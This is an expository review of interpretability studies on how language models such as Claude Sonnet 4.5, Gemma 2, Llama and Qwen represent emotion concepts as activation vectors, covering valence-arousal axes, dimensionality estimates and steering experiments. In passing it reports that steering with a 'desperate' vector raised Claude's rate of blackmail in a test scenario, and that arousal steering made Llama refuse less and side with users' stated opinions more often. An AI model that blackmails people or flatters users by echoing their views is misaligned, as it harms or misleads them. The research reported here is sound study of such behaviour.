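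| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, lonely, nostalgic |

Fear and anger are neighbours on Russell's circle but fall into different clusters here. The Competitive Pride cluster is even harder to explain with two axes, because it contains *proud* and *triumphant* as well as *spiteful* and *vengeful*. These words differ in pleasantness, but all involve being superior to someone or getting the better of them, which resembles the dimension of power or control that Fontaine and colleagues found in human ratings. The comparison with human ratings could not confirm this, because it covered only pleasure and arousal and left out the dominance ratings that Russell and Mehrabian had also collected.

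K-means returns as many clusters as requested, and the researchers tried several values of k before presenting the results for ten, so ten is not a count of basic emotions in Claude. One cluster is also fairly loose, with 41 words that include both *disgusted* and *amazed*. The researchers conclude that valence and arousal organise the space as a whole, while the vectors also encode content specific to each cluster. On that reading, a monitor that kept only valence and arousal would lose most of what distinguishes one emotion vector from another.

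The researchers treat the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors and "do not regard these findings as particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model, which only turns text into vectors, might give a similar layout for the stories, or even for the emotion words alone.

If a table of word vectors has much the same two axes, the axes mostly reflect how people write about emotions, and any system trained on enough of that writing will acquire them. They would then be poor evidence of a mechanism for mood. The prediction that word vectors have these axes has partial support from Hollowell, who found a good part of the valence axis, but little of the arousal axis, in Gemma 2 27B's fixed token vectors, before any layer had run. However, a fixed vector for each word can't produce the Tylenol result, which depends on combining the dose with the rest of the message. Two systems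 can therefore arrange emotions in the same way but use that arrangement very differently.

### One map along at least two sets of directions

A user may be furious while the assistant stays calm. If the model had only one direction for *angry* and one for *calm*, activating both would represent a blend of the two emotions and wouldn't show who felt which. To investigate this, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each party an emotion. They built one set of vectors for the human's emotion and another for the assistant's from the tokens of the human's turns, then did the same with the tokens of the assistant's turns.

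The vectors depend on whether the emotion belongs to the current speaker. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turn is very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Likewise, the vector for the human's anger during the assistant's turn resembles the vector for the assistant's anger during the human's turn. But the vectors for the current speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger are nearly orthogonal, and the same holds on average across the 171 emotions. The vectors from the stories align more closely with the current speaker's vectors.

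The emotion vectors don't seem specific to Claude's character. The researchers obtained very similar vectors when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The two sets of vectors point in different directions but have almost the same internal layout. If *angry* is close to *furious* and far from *serene* among the present-speaker vectors, the same is true among the other-speaker vectors. The researchers computed the 171 × 171 table of cosines within each set and found that the two tables were highly similar. Similarly, a map on the floor and a copy on the wall lie in different planes but show the same distances between towns.

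This gives "how many dimensions" two possible answers. Let S be the sum of the eigenvalues for one set of vectors and Q the sum of their squares, so that its participation ratio is S²/Q. An exact copy at right angles has the same eigenvalues. Pooling the two sets, each centred on its own mean, makes every eigenvalue appear twice, up to a common scale factor that cancels:

PR = (2S)² / 2Q = 2 × S²/Q

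If each set has a participation ratio of 8, the pooled set therefore has a ratio of 16, even though the model has not learned any new distinctions between emotions. Analyzing either set alone would give 8 and would not reveal the duplication.

The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors are not entirely separate, so counting both sets at most doubles the number of dimensions for Claude. Although the two vectors for a given emotion are nearly orthogonal, the other speaker's anger has a cosine of 0.36 with the present speaker being *sorry* and 0.34 with *guilty*. The other speaker's fear is closest to the present speaker being *valiant*, at 0.27, followed by *paranoid* and *vigilant*. The other-speaker vectors therefore seem to include part of the present speaker's likely reaction. Steering partly supports this, since adding the vector for another speaker's fear led Claude to offer reassurance.

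The overlaps tend to pair high arousal in one speaker with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), as when someone calms an agitated friend, but they show almost no correlation in valence (r = 0.07). The researchers caution that this pattern could come from the dialogues, since Claude wrote them and may have done so more convincingly when the two assigned emotions made a plausible pair.

### An active concept or a lasting state

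An emotional state, in the ordinary sense, belongs to someone and lasts for a while. A person who has just had devastating news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. An emotion concept can be active without anyone being in the corresponding state, as when a reader understands the word *grief*. Most of the evidence from Claude indicates that the vectors track emotion concepts, specifically whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next.

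In a test with eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores on the colon after the assistant's label, the last token before the reply, correlated with scores during the reply at 0.87. The correlation was 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. By the colon, the scores largely reflect the tone of the model's upcoming answer rather than the user's emotion.

Another test used short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to the first person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weakly active. The model had retained information about who felt what, but the emotion vectors did not stay active in between.

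The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues with a preamble saying that a character feels one of 15 emotions, and varied what the character does next. The character might show the emotion, hide it, talk about a neutral topic, write a story about people with a different emotion, or discuss how someone else feels. The researchers then used a probe to identify the character's emotion from the activations while the character was speaking. A probe that worked in all five conditions would be a candidate representation of a state that persists whether or not the character shows it.

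On dialogues held back from training, the classifier was right 39 percent of the time for neutral topics and 71 to 83 percent of the time for the other four conditions, compared with under 7 percent by chance. But when the researchers ran the new probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues. For instance, the preamble names the emotion, so a classifier might do well by picking up traces of that statement in later tokens.

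The failure is evidence against a single direction that stays active throughout a character's turns, at least one this method could find. A state could still be encoded nonlinearly, or it could be stored in the attention mechanism's keys and values, which are vectors kept for earlier tokens so that the model can retrieve information from them when processing later ones. A model that can look up a character's sadness whenever it becomes relevant has less need to represent it continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an assistant's apparently steady mood may consist of similar concepts being activated repeatedly. They add that the intuition that emotions must persist comes from brains and may not apply to transformers.

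The researchers also built vectors for the undisplayed emotion in dialogues where a character feels one emotion and displays another. These vectors activate on lines such as "I am not angry" from someone with every reason to be. They are called emotion deflection vectors because they seem to represent the avoidance of an emotion rather than a hidden feeling. Steering with them typically made the model write characters who denied the emotion. It had little or no effect on the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario, whereas steering with the ordinary *desperate* vector raised that rate sharply.

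The deflected anger vector has a very low cosine similarity with the ordinary anger vector. After the researchers removed the components that cover 99 percent of the variance among the story vectors, the deflection vectors kept about 80 percent of their length, or 64 percent of their squared length. Most of what they encode therefore lies outside the space that the 171 story vectors mainly occupy, and a count of dimensions based on those vectors would not include it.

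### Should one emotion have one signature?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these concept vectors. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that even the functional claim goes too far, partly because the vectors are too consistent.

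Goldenberg and Gross argue that human emotions arise through appraisal. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and the brain activity that accompanies fear varies between people and occasions. They cite a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent, specific link between emotion categories and particular brain regions. A model with one stable direction for *afraid* lacks this variability. They therefore think the vectors are better described as abstract semantic representations of emotion concepts than as the states those concepts refer to.

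The two sides are close on that description. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the Claude findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. The dispute is mainly about the word "functional". Goldenberg and Gross reserve it for systems in which an emotion reorganises processing, for example by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions, and they point out that each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure. The sequence of operations is fixed, but the attention weights change with the activations. Experiments could settle whether emotion vectors shift attention the way fear does in people.

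The argument from variability is less convincing than it first appears. A direction in activation space can involve thousands of coordinates, all of which also help represent other things. It is therefore not the counterpart of a brain region, and a model could have a consistent *afraid* direction without any part devoted to fear. The vectors also depend on context in the way appraisal would suggest, as the two Tylenol doses show, and Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly. An emotion can also have more than one signature. Anger has nearly orthogonal directions for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's, and another for anger that a speaker deflects.

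Some of the consistency also comes from the method. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging produces one direction per word, however much the stories differ. Averaging brain scans from 1,200 frightened people would also produce a single pattern. Testing whether fear in Claude is uniform or variable would require measuring how widely the activations for individual fearful passages scatter around their mean, and in which directions. If they scatter widely in directions that the 171 means do not span, individual passages vary along more dimensions than any analysis of the means can reveal.

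## The same measurement in a base model, Gemma 2 27B

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a trained assistant, and it wrote the stories that it then read for the measurement. Either fact could have shaped the result. To test the first, Hollowell repeated the measurement in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, using the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

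Hollowell followed every step that Sofroniew and colleagues had described, including using the same 171 emotion words and removing directions found in neutral dialogues. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them, found that none used the forbidden emotion word, and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

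Here, only the model that reads the stories changes, but the two models differ in developer, architecture, training data and assistant training. A result found in both models is therefore evidence that the layout is not specific to Claude, while a difference in results could come from any of these factors. Claude wrote both sets of stories, so both studies measure how a model represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

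### Close agreement on the two largest axes

Hollowell took the main results from layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through the network, as in the original study.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance share of the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance share of the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and rated pleasure | 0.81 | 0.72 |
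| Second component and rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The third component explains another 11.6 percent in Gemma. The correlations are again based on the 45 words that Russell and Mehrabian's ratings cover, so they are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for pleasure and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and Claude's values lie inside both. The first component hardly correlates with arousal (−0.13) and the second hardly correlates with pleasure (−0.02), so neither component is a blend of pleasure and arousal.

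The clusters match Claude's less well. With k-means set to ten groups, joy, anger and fear form much the same groups as in Claude, but the boundaries of the other groups change when the algorithm starts from different random points. Claude's Competitive Pride cluster, which suggested a dimension of power, does not appear in Hollowell's published grouping. *Proud* and *triumphant* are grouped with joy, while *greedy*, *spiteful* and *vengeful* join a group of contemptuous and suspicious words. This weakens the evidence for a power dimension but does not settle whether one exists, because Hollowell did not test any component against dominance ratings either.

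Hollowell also tested whether the angles between the vectors predict how their scores behave on ordinary text, which bears on statistical independence. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two scores across 831,703 tokens from 723 documents, then compared these correlations with the cosines. The two sets of numbers agreed at 0.907, so in this model, emotion vectors with little geometric overlap usually have weakly correlated scores. The main exceptions are subdued, unpleasant near-synonyms, whose vectors point in similar directions but which tend to appear one at a time in running text. Every document contained some of the highest scores for at least one emotion, so the agreement might be lower on blander text.

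### Why arousal does not count as replicated

Hollowell does not classify arousal as replicated, although it looks like the closest match in the table, at 0.67 against 0.66. Hollowell also requires an axis to stay stable across layers and across lists of different lengths, a requirement that valence meets and arousal narrowly fails.

Hollowell repeated the component analysis at every layer, keeping one orientation fixed throughout because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The second component's correlation with rated arousal is −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It is reliably positive only from layer 27 onward, and peaks at 0.74 at layer 38. The correlation for valence rises much more smoothly, from around 0.5 in the early layers to a plateau of about 0.73 from layer 27.

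The results also depend on the number of emotions analyzed. Sun and colleagues, who worked with 27 emotion categories in Llama and Qwen models, found no single component that captured arousal well. Hollowell drew random subsets of 27 emotions from the 171 and repeated the analysis on each. In about two of every three subsets, arousal moved off the second component. The median correlation fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the subsets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. The two studies therefore disagree much less about the models than their main results suggest.

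The axis probably comes and goes like this in large part because the second and third components explain similar amounts of variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent. If two components had exactly equal variance, any two perpendicular axes in their plane would fit equally well. Suppose one direction in such a plane matches arousal perfectly. If the second component lies 45 degrees away from it, its correlation with arousal is cos 45°, or 0.71. At 90 degrees the correlation is zero, and beyond that it is negative. The model represents arousal equally well in all these cases. When the two variances are only close, a different layer or word list can still rotate the axes a long way.

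Hollowell's figures fit this account. At layer 26, the second component alone correlates with rated arousal at 0.41 in absolute value, while the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71. At layer 31, the combination reaches 0.75, against 0.67 for the second component alone. A regression on several components predicts rated arousal with a correlation of 0.89, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues obtained with the same method. Some of this gain is automatic, because adding components can never worsen a fit on the words used to make it.

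So Gemma 2 27B represents arousal, though not reliably as its second-largest axis. Both dimensions of the circumplex, valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation), can be read from the model, but only valence has its own stable axis. Arousal also seems harder to read with methods that do not use principal components. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) trained probes on ratings by native speakers of several languages, and the probes consistently recovered valence better than arousal in both Qwen3 and Ministral3.

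### What the vocabulary already contains

Hollowell built a baseline from the embedding table alone, which holds the fixed token vectors that the model looks up before its first layer runs. For each story, Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors from the 50th token onward, then built 171 emotion vectors from these averages in the usual way. Word order and context don't affect these emotion vectors, so any structure they show comes from which words the stories contain.

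A good deal of structure is already there. The first component correlates with rated pleasure at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. *Afraid* and *scared* have a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987. The table of cosines between emotions has a similarity of 0.88 to the one from layer 31, about the same as the tables from the first twelve layers. The stories never name their emotion, but a story about a cheerful person presumably contains more pleasant words than one about a frightened person, which would be enough to produce part of a valence axis.

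Arousal is the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 with the second component in the baseline. Hollowell concludes that the network's layers have to build the arousal representation. Hollowell later found the same contrast in six Gemma 2 models, where baseline correlations were 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the baseline comparison also measures arousal on the second component alone. Up to layer 26, arousal lines up best with the first or third component, and the same could be true before the first layer. Hollowell cites older research that suggests this is possible. Psychologists could recover human affect ratings from simple word embeddings, but arousal did not show up among the leading components. The 0.18 figure shows that arousal is not the second axis of the stories' vocabulary. A regression on several components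 of the baseline vectors would be a fairer test of whether the vocabulary contains any information about arousal.

### Between 6.4 and 9.6 dimensions

The three published shares have already given a rough range of six to ten for the participation ratio. The calculation below, which is ours and not Hollowell's, shows where the limits come from. The ratio is 1 over the sum of the squared shares, to which the three known ones contribute

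0.267² + 0.134² + 0.116² = 0.1027

The shares themselves add up to 0.517, which leaves 0.483 for the other components, of which there are at most 167.

The ratio is highest if the remaining variance is spread evenly over all 167:

0.1027 + 0.483² / 167 = 0.1041, so PR = 1 / 0.1041 ≈ 9.6

It is lowest if the remaining variance is packed into as few components as possible. No later component can be larger than the third, so the tightest packing is four components of 0.116 and one of 0.019:

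0.1027 + 4 × 0.116² + 0.019² = 0.1569, so PR = 1 / 0.1569 ≈ 6.4

In the later study, Hollowell measured this model's participation ratio directly and got 8.39, near the middle of the range above. The study also covered two smaller Gemma 2 models and the assistant-trained ("tuned") version of each size.

| Gemma 2 model | First component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Participation ratio |
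|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 6.90 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 6.88 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 7.34 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 7.61 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 8.39 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 8.27 |

If the emotion vectors lay in a plane and the first two components kept their ratio of about two to one, the participation ratio would be 1.8. The measured ratio is several times that, so a pure circumplex has far too few dimensions for this model. If each of the 171 words had an unrelated direction, the ratio would be close to 170. The measured ratio is about a twentieth of that because the list is full of near-synonyms that share most of their direction. For example, *afraid* and *scared* have a cosine of 0.987, so 97 percent of the squared length of *afraid* lies along *scared*.

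One axis is large and a long series of others is smaller, so a ratio of 8.39 doesn't mean that the model has eight basic emotions. Nobody has yet worked out what most of the smaller axes encode. The figure also comes from a single list of emotion words, which leans towards the unpleasant. Of the 171 emotions, 93 fall on the negative side of Gemma's valence axis, and Hollowell traced this tilt to the list by comparing the positions with independent human ratings.

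The estimate also applies to only one layer. At layer 10, the first component holds 43 percent of the variance. That alone limits the participation ratio to at most 5.4 (1/0.43²), which is below the lowest value possible at layer 31. Two researchers using the same model and stories could report five dimensions or eight, depending on which layer they measured.

The six-model table also isolates the effect of assistant training, which the comparison with Claude could not do. Within each size, assistant training raises the valence correlation slightly and lowers the arousal correlation, but all these changes are smaller than the thresholds Hollowell fixed in advance. The participation ratio changes by less than 0.3. In the Gemma 2 family, at least, pretraining on text produces nearly all of the layout.

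Size makes more of a difference. Hollowell had predicted that the first component would take a larger share in larger models, and the opposite happened, although valence stayed about as closely tied to it. Larger models do not tell the emotions apart any worse, since a simple classifier picked the right emotion for new stories about equally well at every size. (Size is not the only difference here. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger one and the 27B model from scratch.)

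The apparent rise in the arousal correlation with model size is less certain. In the 2B base model, the correlation is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, so moving the measurement by one layer removes almost all of the gap between the smallest and largest base models.

Hollowell also estimated the local dimension of the 171 vectors from each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and got about 4.3 at every size. Neither this estimate nor the participation ratio has an error margin, but the gap between them suggests a curved or clustered arrangement, in which neighbouring emotions vary in fewer ways than the whole set does.

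### Other stories and other models

Hollowell varied the model but kept the same writer for the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben and colleagues varied both. They had two small assistant models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write 1,539 stories about the 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from each model using both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

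| Model that reads | Model that wrote the stories | Peak for valence | Peak for arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence is strong in all four rows. Arousal depends far more on which model wrote the stories than on which model reads them. Both models, including Apertus-8B, score about twice as high on Gemma's stories, so models don't simply do best on their own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, but they did not analyse the texts. There are also only nine stories per emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200, and the best of 30 or 40 layers will look somewhat better than a layer chosen in advance.

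In some models, even valence does not stay on the first component at every layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, its correlation with that component drops from around 0.8 at layer 16 to below 0.15 at layer 17. In Apertus-8B, the correlation is close to zero for the first half of the network and then climbs. The overall arrangement of the emotions in Gemma-4-E4B hardly changes where the correlation drops, so valence has probably moved to another component there, much as arousal does in Gemma 2 27B.

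In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that the similarities between emotion vectors depended more on the source material than on the model. They extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that accept images and text, using stories, photographs of faces and synthetic pictures, and compared the resulting tables of similarities between emotions. The median agreement was 0.95 between different models given the same kind of material, and 0.66 within one model given different kinds.

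The first two components explain 55 to 75 percent of the variance in that study, compared with 40 percent in Gemma 2 27B. This difference is weak evidence for a flatter space, because six centred vectors span at most five dimensions, so two components would explain at least 40 percent of the variance even if it were spread equally. With 171 vectors, two components would explain only 1.2 percent under an equal spread.

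An informal replication called *Gemotions* is closer to Hollowell's in scale. It applied the Claude recipe to Gemma 4 31B, an assistant model compressed to four bits per weight, using 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini. At two-thirds depth, the first three components explain 36.9, 11.7 and 10.2 percent of the variance, and the first five explain 70 percent. Arithmetic like that above gives a participation ratio between about 5.5 and 6.0. This is lower than in any of the six Gemma 2 models, so the rise with size in that family may not carry over to a newer one. The different stories and the compression could also explain the drop. The second component runs from words like *stubborn* and *vindictive* to *serene* and *nostalgic*. The project's documentation calls it a disposition axis because it does not correspond cleanly to arousal.

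Given such differences, it is unclear how far figures can be compared across studies. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured 21 emotions in twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same procedure for each. Jeong made a table of the cosines between emotions for each model, then correlated the tables across models. Among the assistant versions of five model families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Base and assistant versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 or more, in line with what Hollowell found for Gemma 2. The sixth family, the small Gemma 3 1B, agreed poorly with the rest. Its base version gives almost parallel activations even for unrelated neutral sentences, so Jeong treats its cosines as unreliable.

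Jeong then kept the model fixed and changed the procedure. Both versions built emotion vectors from text that the model itself generated, but they differed in eight details:

- the number of prompts and the number of samples
- whether the model picked its words at random, and how long it wrote
- the token position and the layer from which the activations came
- whether the text had chat formatting, and which reference mean Jeong subtracted

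The tables produced by measuring the same model in two ways were almost uncorrelated (0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B), although different models measured in the same way agreed well.

The size of this effect is uncertain. One procedure used a single prompt and a single sample, while the other used five prompts and ten samples, so noise may account for much of the disagreement. Jeong changed all eight details at once and so cannot say which mattered most. The paper also describes one of the two conditions as 16-bit in one place and 8-bit in another. With everything else held fixed, the 16-bit and 8-bit tables correlated at only 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama, so precision alone had a clear effect.

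## A valence-arousal plane fitted in Llama and Qwen models

Sun and colleagues started from ratings of valence and arousal and fitted the directions that best reproduce those ratings. The researchers in the Claude and Gemma studies instead found the principal components first, then checked whether any of them resembled valence or arousal. Statisticians call the fitted directions supervised, because the ratings guide the fit, and call principal components unsupervised.

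An unsupervised axis comes with a share of the variance, which tells us how large it is. A supervised axis shows that the ratings can be recovered from the vectors, even if the axis explains very little of the variance.

### How the fit works

Sun and colleagues used the assistant models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Their procedure at each layer was as follows:

1. Build a vector for each of 27 emotions from the labelled Reddit comments (a collection called GoEmotions), with neutral comments as the reference.
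2. Ask the model to rate each of the 27 label words for valence and arousal, from −1 to +1, and average its answers over three wordings of the question.
3. Subtract the mean of the 27 vectors, find the principal components and keep the first k. Each emotion now has k scores, one per component.
4. Find the weights on those scores that best predict the valence ratings. The weighted sum of the components is the valence axis.
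5. Do the same for arousal, scale both axes to length 1, and remove any overlap between them so that they are exactly perpendicular.

Step 4 is a ridge regression:

β̂ = the β that minimises ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z is the 27 × k table of scores, y holds the 27 ratings minus their mean, and β holds the k weights. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

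In Llama, the first component alone matches the valence ratings at 0.89 in layer 4 and above 0.80 in most of the middle layers. No single component matches arousal better than 0.54. Fitting several components together raises these figures to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, fitted to the model's own ratings | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
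| Arousal, fitted to the model's own ratings | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Arousal, fitted to human ratings | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Radius of the fitted circle | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Circularity | 4.08 | 3.13 | 2.76 |

### Why a good fit to 27 points is weak evidence

A regression on 27 emotions will fit any ratings if it has enough components. Without the ridge penalty, k components would explain an average of k/26 of the variance even if the ratings were random numbers. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 with 5 components, 0.62 with 10 and 0.88 with 20, and a perfect fit with 26.

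The penalty lowers these figures by an amount that depends on λ. Sun and colleagues don't report k, λ, or any cross-validation, which would mean fitting the axes without some of the emotions and then predicting their ratings. The 0.87 for arousal could therefore reflect a strong signal or mostly the flexibility of the fit. Valence doesn't have this problem, since one component reaches 0.89 before any fitting.

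The arousal ratings are also lopsided. Llama rated 24 of the 27 labels above zero and relief at exactly 0. Only disappointment (−0.47) and sadness (−0.60) were negative. By our calculation from the published ratings, those two labels account for 58 percent of the variance in arousal. A direction that only separated them from the other 25 would already correlate with the ratings at 0.79.

Replacing the model's ratings with human ones gives another sign that the data only loosely determine the arousal axis. The valence axes fitted to the two sets of ratings have a cosine above 0.90 at every layer in all three models, but for the arousal axes Sun and colleagues report only that the cosine stays above 0.65. Two directions with a cosine of 0.65 share 42 percent of their squared length. Sun and colleagues plausibly take the agreement as a sign that the models have learned to rate emotions much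 as people do. But when many directions fit 27 ratings, we would also expect to find fairly different directions that both fit well.

The best check in the paper uses words that mostly played no part in fitting the two axes. Sun and colleagues ran 44,728 English words through Llama, projected each word's activation onto the axes, and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer. The valence axis therefore accounts for half of the variation in how pleasant people find the words, and the arousal axis for about 5 percent of the variation in arousal ratings.

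Sun and colleagues say the gap arises because arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. This may explain part of the gap, and other researchers have also found arousal harder to predict from words. But the people who rated the words saw no context either. The arousal axis depends heavily on sadness and disappointment in Reddit comments, so it might not carry over to the rest of the vocabulary.

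### A ring or a filled disc?

Sun and colleagues also projected the 27 vectors onto the fitted plane and fitted a circle to the points. They measured circularity as the points' mean distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio has no upper limit, because the standard deviation approaches zero as the points approach a perfect circle.

The paper gives no value for comparison, but points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius 1 have a mean distance from the centre of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.236, which gives a circularity of 2.83. Llama, at 4.08, is clearly more ring-like than that. Qwen3 8B, at 3.13, is only slightly above the disc, and Qwen3 14B, at 2.76, is slightly below it. The models' figures are also somewhat inflated, because the fitting procedure chooses the centre that makes the distances as equal as possible. The claim of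 a circle therefore has some support in Llama and very little in the two Qwen models.

Some of the ring also comes from the ratings. Llama gave no label a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, so a plot of the ratings alone has a hole in the middle. The better the axes reproduce the ratings, the more closely a plot of the vectors must resemble that plot. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that their method doesn't guarantee a circle, because the vectors come from comments and the ratings from single words.

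### What lies outside the plane

Even a perfect ring would not show that affect in these models is two-dimensional, because the projection reduces each 4,096-entry vector to two numbers. If the vectors for fear and anger differed only along a third axis, they would land on the same point in the plot. Applying the same procedure to dominance ratings, which Sun and colleagues suggest as future work, would produce a dominance axis, and with enough components that axis would also fit well.

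Testing whether the emotion representations are two-dimensional would require the share of variance outside the plane, which the paper doesn't report. No plane can capture more variance than the first two principal components, which hold 40 to 45 percent in the six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell measured. Any valence-arousal plane in those models therefore leaves out at least 55 percent. The share left out may be lower in Llama, because it would be based on 27 emotions rather than 171.

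Supervision has the clear advantage that it can recover arousal whichever component it falls on. That component changes with the list of emotions, which largely explains why Sun and colleagues found no arousal component while Hollowell did. Even 45 words are too few to keep arousal on the same component. When Hollowell recomputed the components from only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal moved from the second component to the third in all six Gemma 2 models, where it still correlated with the ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. The ideal analysis would find the arousal axis by supervision, test it on emotions left out of the fit, and then measure how much variance it explains.

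*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) has a similar limitation because the researchers chose the number of dimensions, three, in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into many rarely active parts, to extract features from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B for thousands of English and Chinese emotion words. They then compressed those features into three dimensions, using emotion labels as a guide. Valence and arousal were the main organising principles of the compressed space.

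### Steering within the plane

Fitted axes could still be useful controls, so Sun and colleagues steered Llama in twelve directions around the plane, 30 degrees apart, at 45 strengths. Llama responded to 130 prompts that avoid emotional wording, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." A separate model trained to judge affect then scored the replies for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. These are the changes at the greatest strength:

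| Direction of the push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the arousal axis barely changes valence, so the two axes don't have the same effect. But steering valence in either direction raises arousal, and steering towards pleasant raises it as much as steering along the arousal axis does. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the same tendency that produces the V shape in human ratings of valence and arousal.

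It was also much harder to make the text calmer than to make it more excited, even though unsteered replies averaged 3.29 for arousal, which left plenty of room to go down. One possible reason is again the list of emotions, which has too few calm ones to show what calm text looks like.

The largest changes are less reliable because some of the scores in the table probably come from damaged text. In separate tests at the same strength, 29 to 71 percent of arousal-steered replies were out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's normal text, as were 84 to 94 percent of replies steered towards unpleasant. However, Sun and colleagues report that clear patterns emerge at lower strengths, where such replies are rare. Because all twelve directions lie in the plane, the experiment can show that valence and arousal are partly separate controls but can't reveal a third.

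### Refusal, agreement and the first word of a reply

Steering along the same axes also affects behaviour with no obvious link to mood. Raising arousal made Llama refuse fewer requests and agree more often with users' stated opinions, and lowering it did the opposite. On political questions, for example, Llama sided with the user 78 percent of the time without steering, 61 percent with lower arousal and 84 percent with higher arousal. Arousal steering changed refusal in the same direction in both Qwen models, though the steering had to be about seven times as strong. Valence steering also changed refusal and agreement, but less consistently.

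Sun and colleagues explain these effects through changes in the probabilities of particular words, which they call lexical mediation. In Llama, 83 percent of refusals begin with "I", compared with 5 percent of compliant replies, which often begin with "Here" or "Yes". A token's probability depends on how well the residual stream aligns with that token's stored output vector. If the output vectors of refusal words point slightly towards low arousal, pushing the residual stream towards high arousal makes those words less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from its opening.

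Part of this account is well supported, since arousal steering steadily shifted the balance of probability between the two groups of opening words in the predicted direction, and refusals changed along with it. The evidence is weaker on why arousal should be the axis that matters. On average, the refusal words lie at −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, and the compliance words at +0.012 and roughly 0. By these figures, the two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, yet arousal was the more reliable control. The paper also gives the angle between the groups as 256 degrees, which would make arousal the main difference, but that angle doesn't match the averages.

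In another experiment, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 such words at the values they had when the reply began. Refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 percent, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. Refusals clearly depend on these words, as expected, since refusals consist largely of them. With the words frozen, mild steering towards low arousal raised refusals from 26 to 44 percent, a larger change than the rise from 86.5 to 90 percent without freezing. This contradicts the paper's claim that freezing the words also makes the effect of steering collapse. The frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, in which case the result is compatible with lexical mediation but doesn't test it.

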